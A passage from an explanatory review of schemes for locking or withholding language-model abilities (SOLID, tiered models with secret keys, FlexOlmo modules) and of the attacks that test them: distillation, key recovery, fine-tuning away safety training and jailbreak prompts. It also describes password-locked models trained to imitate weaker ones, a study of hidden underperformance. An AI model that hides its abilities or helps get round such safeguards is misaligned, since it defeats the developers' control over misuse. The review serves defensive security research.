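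Damage was only weakly related to difficulty in OPT-350M, a small model with 24 layers, where the correlation was −0.33. Hiding the second pair of layers gave a score of 9.3, close to the 10.9 for hiding every layer. But the trained replica still averaged 22.9, compared with 25.0 for the original model and 15.3 for a replica with every layer missing. Hiding any single pair protected the model much less than hiding all the layers, and hiding a middle pair worked slightly better than hiding the first. The researchers acknowledge that their score is unreliable for small models.

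Chameleon is a more striking example. Its damaged output rows prevented it from producing images, but half an hour of training repaired them.

### How hard the attackers tried

The standard attack used 51,000 examples, half from MMLU's practice questions and half from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the full set had at most about 26 million tokens. The attacker trained Llama2-70B on the full set three times and the smaller models five times.

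Huang and colleagues also tried up to 500,000 examples on Llama2-7B, adding conversations, maths problems and answers written by OpenAI's models. The average ratio against SOLID rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%, while against DarkneTZ it rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. Collecting ten times as many examples of this sort therefore does little to defeat SOLID. The attack that trained the replacement on hidden states also failed, even after 30 passes through the data.

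But *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) shows that much longer training can replace parts of every layer in a language model. The paper describes a defence whose first step closely resembles an attack on hidden layers. The researchers removed the feed-forward block from every layer of Qwen3-0.6B and trained new networks of a different shape to imitate the blocks. Each new network learned from the inputs and outputs of the block it replaced, for 500,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 2 billion tokens in total. That is nearly 80 times as many as in SOLID's standard dataset.

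The original Qwen model scored 40.3 on MMLU. It scored 31.1 after every feed-forward block was replaced, and 36.8 after further training on the original's logits. The replacements contained errors at every depth, including the first layer, but the model still worked. This is evidence against the idea that small early errors ruin the computation in all later layers.

The comparison with SOLID isn't exact. Sakamoto and colleagues kept the original attention steps and could read the exact input and output of each block. Somebody attacking two hidden layers sees only what goes into the first and what comes out of the second, and must also learn the attention steps. The model Sakamoto and colleagues used was also less than a hundredth the size of Llama2-70B. Still, their result suggests that SOLID's attackers probably failed because they trained too little rather than because nobody could build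 a good replacement. A test with 2 billion tokens on a single hidden layer would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published one.

A failed distillation attack can be misleading, as an earlier scheme called TaylorMLP shows. TaylorMLP publishes a model's feed-forward weights in a transformed form that still lets users run the model. To test the scheme on Llama-3-8B, *Taylor Unswift* (2024) replaced the protected weights with random numbers and trained them to imitate the original. The copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was above 250, compared with 12.72 for the original.

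*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* nevertheless describes an attack that defeats this protection by recovering the weights from their published form, without distillation. That attack doesn't work on SOLID, which publishes no transformed copy of its hidden layers. But Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that tests can easily make safeguards for open models look more durable than they are.

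An attacker could also try to extract SOLID's hidden layers instead of replacing them. The embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, seem to have been public in these experiments, so the attacker would know the exact input to the first hidden layer. Shi and Fu recovered close copies of single feed-forward blocks under similar conditions, but a whole layer also contains an attention step, and secure hardware might accept only tokens, not arbitrary numbers. Huang and colleagues did not test extraction, and there seems to be no published attack on SOLID or independent replication of it.

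### Better starting points than random weights

All three of SOLID's attacks start with random weights in the hidden layers, although a better starting point was available for its largest test model. That model was the chat version of Llama2-70B, which Meta made by further training a base model it had also published. An attacker could use the base model's bottom two layers as the starting weights for the hidden layers.

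Nobody has reported how well attacks on language models with hidden layers work when they start from a public ancestor, meaning a published model from which the target was derived. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on locked image classifiers started from such an ancestor, and their results suggest that this approach would work well. Zhou and colleagues, whose team includes one of the SOLID researchers, assume in their attacks on scrambled models that the attacker can identify the ancestor with standard fingerprinting techniques. SOLID's results may therefore apply only to models that a developer trained from scratch and never published in any version.

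The comparison with hiding every layer has a similar weakness, because the attacker in that case tried to train a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights on 51,000 examples. No sensible attacker would do that, since other models are free to download. In the same experiments, Mistral-7B scored 62.50 on MMLU before any attack or fine-tuning, which is 99% of Llama2-70B's score. If an attacker had offered the unmodified Mistral-7B as the replica, its average distillation ratio across all the tests would have been about 102%, although only 72% in maths.

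Hiding all of Llama2-70B would thus have given little protection against somebody who wanted a model with those general abilities, so matching that protection is a low standard. SOLID could protect more in a model with an ability that no public model has, but the experiments didn't include such a model.

### Protection from copying without protection from repurposing

Huang and colleagues treat easy fine-tuning as a benefit because they want customers to be able to adapt the model, but it also helps anyone with a harmful purpose. With the hidden layers running as usual, a customer can train the public 97.5% of Llama2-70B on any data. With the bottom two layers hidden, the model scored 62.40 on maths, compared with 64.06 for the fully public model. This suggests that hiding those layers would hardly hinder a customer who wanted to remove the model's safety training, though the researchers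 didn't test that.

SOLID also does little against attacks that need no copy of the model, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In a test of prompts designed to make Llama2-7B ignore its restrictions, 26.5% succeeded against SOLID and 24.9% against SAP-DP, while a defence built to stop such prompts reduced the success rate to zero.

Sakamoto and colleagues designed their defence for the opposite case, in which every weight is published. They lock a model by replacing its feed-forward blocks with networks about 145 steps deep, which are slow to train and need a lot of memory. In one test, fine-tuning the locked Qwen model took at least 6.4 times as much computation as bringing the original to the same quality. Honest users who fine-tune the model need the extra computation too. An attacker can also train ordinary blocks to imitate the locked ones, using roughly as much computation as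 it took to lock the model, and then share the result.

Like the other locked designs, SOLID at least lets the developer control who runs the model. That control is strongest in the 2024 version, where the bottom layers stay on the developer's servers. Every prompt must pass through them, so the developer can read and refuse it. But the developer doesn't see how the customer has changed the layers above, or the model's final answer. In the on-premises version, customers keep their prompts private, so the developer can't screen them.

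## A secret key in place of a missing part: tiered language models

A developer who hides two layers of a language model has to run them for every customer, either on a server or in secure hardware. In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues proposed the tiered language model, which avoids this. The developer publishes every weight and withholds only a key, which unlocks extra abilities by rearranging about 5% of the weights.

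### Two models in one file

In a toy example, a program multiplies its input by the first of two stored numbers and adds the second. If the numbers are 2 and 3, an input of 5 gives 13. Swapping the two numbers makes the program perform a different calculation without storing anything new, and the same input gives 17.

A tiered model's key lists pairs of units in different layers that swap weights. The units are either attention heads, which are attention steps that run in parallel within a layer, or single neurons from the feed-forward blocks. Applying the key a second time restores the public version.

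A developer can't add a key to a finished model, because each layer has learned to work with the units it already has. When El Feghali and colleagues made random swaps involving 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, a loss of about half its lead over guessing. They also applied a key to an ordinary model with 180 million parameters, which badly damaged its ability to predict English text. Training it on 2 billion tokens of Spanish then restored that ability only partly.

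### Training both versions together

The developer therefore has to train both versions together from the start. Before training, the developer generates a random key, then runs ordinary text through both versions. Training adjusts the 5% of the parameters that the key moves based only on the keyed version's errors, and the other 95% based on the average of both versions' errors. Because the public version's errors don't affect the 5%, that version learns to depend mostly on the rest.

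In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable 5% on private data, using the keyed version. The same numbers also sit in the public version, in their other places, so changing them could damage it. The training therefore minimises

error on private data + 0.1 × drift of the public version

where the drift measures how far the public version's predictions on ordinary text have moved since the first stage.

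Running all the text through both versions doubles the compute needed for pretraining. But in tests on the smaller model, the keyed version did almost as well when it ran only on every 20th step, which adds about 5% to the compute. The public version also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to predict English equally well.

El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 180 million parameters would fit into 5.85 kibibytes, about two pages of plain text, and the key for one with 200 billion parameters into 539 kibibytes. These are theoretical minimums, and their actual key files are larger. A LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well as the smaller keyed model takes up 3 mebibytes, about 560 times the minimum size of that model's key.

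This design follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than withholding an encoder does, because the key is the only secret. However, a single leaked key would unlock every downloaded copy.

### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, from scratch on English web text. Models this small can't do the dangerous things a developer might want to restrict, so the researchers used harmless abilities as stand-ins.

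| Private ability | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Spanish text | 650 million | Improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions (win rate) | 650 million | Over 85% | About 15% |
| Recalling 400 invented biographies | 180 million | All correct | None correct |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. The two rates add up to about 100%, and the keyed version's rate started near 50%, which suggests that the judge compared the two versions directly. If so, the result shows that the keyed version followed instructions much better than the public one, but not how well it followed them compared with other chatbots.

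The biographies allowed a more exact test. Each invented person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary such as $83,472, which a model is unlikely to guess. The researchers gave the model three of the facts and asked for the fourth.

They also built a model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, in which each higher level of access included the languages of the levels below it. Adding the languages barely changed how well the public version predicted English.

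### Three attacks by the designers

The researchers then attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. In one attack, they fine-tuned all the weights of the public version on half of the biographies, without using the key. The fine-tuned model soon got all of those biographies right but none of the others, even after 100 passes through the data. Two models with no earlier training on any biographies gave the same result, so the hidden knowledge did not help the attacker.

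The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew only part of the key by applying 100 random portions of each size. The model recalled almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, and then its accuracy rose steeply.

The third attack used weight size to look for keyed units, since keyed neurons tend to have smaller weights than others. The attacker knew how many units the key moves and how the scheme grouped their weights, and picked exactly that many units. About 54% of the picks were right, so the attacker also found about 54% of the keyed units (an F1 score of about 54%). In the model with three keys, the best F1 score for heads and neurons together was about 41%. An attacker who identified the keyed units would still not know where each one belongs.

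El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security and did not test attackers who adapt to the scheme, for example by combining clues from the weights with a structured search for the key. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the scheme or a reply to it since June. The laboratory behind it has made such work easier by publishing tiered models with up to 650 million parameters. McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* comes with its key, so researchers can try to recover the key from the weights and check their answer.

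### A password in the prompt

Earlier schemes put the secret in the prompt instead of the weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They wanted to know whether developers could uncover abilities that a model hides, not to protect the models.

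Fine-tuning without the password usually restored the model's hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn less from a one-letter answer than from a page of working.

Demonstrations in one subject also often unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. An attacker without good demonstrations could often unlock the model by rewarding its correct answers, as long as the locked model already got some right.

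Locking a model from the start of its training helped a little. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards, but it was still possible.

A password-locked model still has the ability but has learned to use it only when given the password. Fine-tuning changes that rule, much as half an hour of training gave Chameleon's inner layers a way to output pictures. In the public version of a tiered model, however, the keyed units are in the wrong layers, so the calculation that recalls the biographies never runs.

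The fine-tuning test run by El Feghali and colleagues is not equivalent to the one used for password locking, though they present the results as a sharp contrast. Coding problems share a skill, so training on a few solutions can bring out the ability to solve the rest, whereas the biographies are unrelated facts, and learning one person's salary gives no clue to another's. A fairer test would fine-tune the public version on a little Spanish and measure whether it learns faster than a model without hidden Spanish. The researchers report no such test for Spanish or for following instructions.

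Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that protection through secret triggers should be presumed insecure unless rigorous, standardised tests show otherwise. Tiered models use a different kind of secret, but the three attacks their designers ran fall well short of that standard of testing.

### Leaving out a module

A developer can also train a restricted ability into a separate module and leave it out of the release. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that several organisations can extend without sharing their data. Each organisation copies the feed-forward blocks of a public 7-billion-parameter model and trains the copy, called an expert, on its own text while the original stays frozen. A small router then chooses which experts process each token.

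With experts for maths, code and educational text, the model scored 50.7 on maths and 17.3 on coding, compared with 8.1 and 1.0 for the public model alone. Leaving out an expert removes everything the model learned from that organisation's data, because no other part was trained on it.

Shi and colleagues also tried to make the models reproduce 10,000 documents from the maths data by supplying the opening words. The model with the maths expert reproduced 0.7% of them, and a model trained directly on the maths data reproduced 1.6%. The public model, which was not trained on this data, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings had a predictable continuation.

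FlexOlmo protects data well, but it was not designed to stop people from adding abilities. Anyone with the public model and suitable text, including an attacker, can use FlexOlmo's training method to train a compatible substitute for a withheld expert.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained the modules and the shared model in a single run. The restricted subjects in their main tests were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a restricted subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared parameters. When the researchers removed a subject's module, the remaining model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model that had never trained on it. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

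Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete such modules before publishing a model. To test this, they fine-tuned the remaining model on about half a million tokens of restricted text. It resisted this training about as well as a model that had never seen the subject, and much better than one trained to forget it afterwards. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability in either case.

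El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding learned modules undermines open release, partly because outsiders can't study what is withheld. Tiered models solve only part of this problem, because outsiders can read every weight but can't run or examine the private version without the key.

Removing a module does not always remove an ability. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes adapters that make a chatbot refuse requests for features the customer hasn't paid for, such as maths or database queries. The provider attaches them on its own servers, where the best adversarial prompts got past them no more than 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% for password locking. But the adapters only block abilities that the underlying model still has, so if the provider published that model without them, anyone could use the locked features.

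### Absent information and implied information

Whether an attacker can infer a hidden part depends on how closely the released part constrains it. Suppose a developer publishes the list 2, 4, 6, _, 10. Anybody can guess that the missing number is 8. If the developer had chosen the missing number by rolling dice, studying the rest of the list would not reveal it.

As with the missing 8, the released parts constrain many withheld components. A speech decoder limits what a working encoder can produce, and a language model's public layers and logits determine its output layer.

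Even a random secret can be easy to find if the attacker can compare the protected weights with those of a public ancestor, as Liu and colleagues did with ArrowCloak. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) proves a general condition for this kind of matching. Let τ be the change that fine-tuning made to the public weights, and let δ be the smallest distance between those weights and any reordered version of them. Matching is certain to recover the secret order if

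size of τ < δ / 2

Suppose the public weights are 1, 5 and 9, and fine-tuning changes them to 1.2, 4.9 and 9.3. The size of the change is the square root of 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3², or about 0.37. The smallest reordering swaps two neighbours, such as 1 and 5, and changes the list by the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.66. Half of that is 2.83, far more than 0.37, so an attacker who sees the fine-tuned weights in any order can restore the original order.

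A tiered model trained from scratch has no earlier public version in the keyed arrangement, so this attack doesn't apply directly. But a developer who published the model before and after the private training would reveal which units are keyed, because that training changes only those units.

The key is also not independent of the released weights, since the developer draws it at random but then trains the weights to work with it. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognise the right one, because it would turn the public model into another fluent model of English. The scheme's security therefore depends on that search being too hard, as a cipher's does.

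A key of 5.85 kibibytes has about 48,000 bits, so the number of possible keys has more than 14,000 digits. That is too many to try, but a large number of keys doesn't guarantee security. Newspaper cryptograms that replace each letter with another have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people solve them by hand. They can work out a few letters at a time, because each correct letter makes the text look more like English.

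The partial-key test is evidence that tiered models don't reveal progress in this way, since knowing 85% of the key was almost as useless as knowing 5%. But the researchers measured only how accurately the model recalled biographies. They didn't report a more sensitive measure, such as how well the model predicts ordinary English, which might improve with each correct swap.

The attacker also doesn't need the exact key. The neurons in a layer all add their results to the same sum, so their order makes no difference, and the same is true of attention heads. The attacker therefore has to find only the layer where each keyed unit belongs, not the unit it traded places with. There are still far too many combinations to try blindly, but each keyed unit was trained to work in its other layer, and its weights may show signs of this. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

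Withholding a module like FlexOlmo's avoids this risk. If a developer trains an expert on invented biographies and withholds it, the published weights contain no trace of the biographies. In a tiered model, the published file contains the biographies, and anyone who finds or steals the key can read them all.

### Training the ability again

An attacker with suitable data doesn't need the key. In the instruction test, the keyed version's win rate passed 85% within 500 training steps on Alpaca, a public dataset. The full run of 4,773 steps took about an hour and a half on eight H100 graphics processors, so the first 500 took about 10 minutes. Someone without the key could train the public version on the same data, probably with a similar amount of computation, since the public version learned new material about as fast as an ordinary model in the biography attack.

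Spanish would take longer. The private training took about 10 hours on the same number of processors, and pretraining took about three and a half days. An attacker starting from scratch could skip the keyed version and finish pretraining in about half that time, or 42 hours, then spend 10 hours on Spanish. If the attacker's Spanish training works as well as the developer's, the protection from withholding the key is about 10/52, or 19%, by the measure introduced at the start. The actual protection is lower because other open models can already process and generate Spanish text.

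The biographies are different because the attacker can't look up the salaries of invented people. A key therefore protects private facts better than common skills. How well it would protect a dangerous skill depends on whether an attacker can find good training data for that skill, and the tests on Spanish and invented people can't show that.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods for suppressing knowledge prevent a model from learning it later. They applied several of these methods to a model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned it on those facts. During fine-tuning, a score for how readily the model reproduced the facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another.

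Li and colleagues propose making the model itself harder to fine-tune on a forbidden subject. Before release, the developer finds the units that change most when a copy of the model learns that subject. The developer then trains the model so that text on the subject pushes those units into a range where their gradients are close to zero, which leaves little gradient for fine-tuning to use. In their experiments, this slowed relearning more than earlier methods did. A developer could try it on the public version of a tiered model, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.
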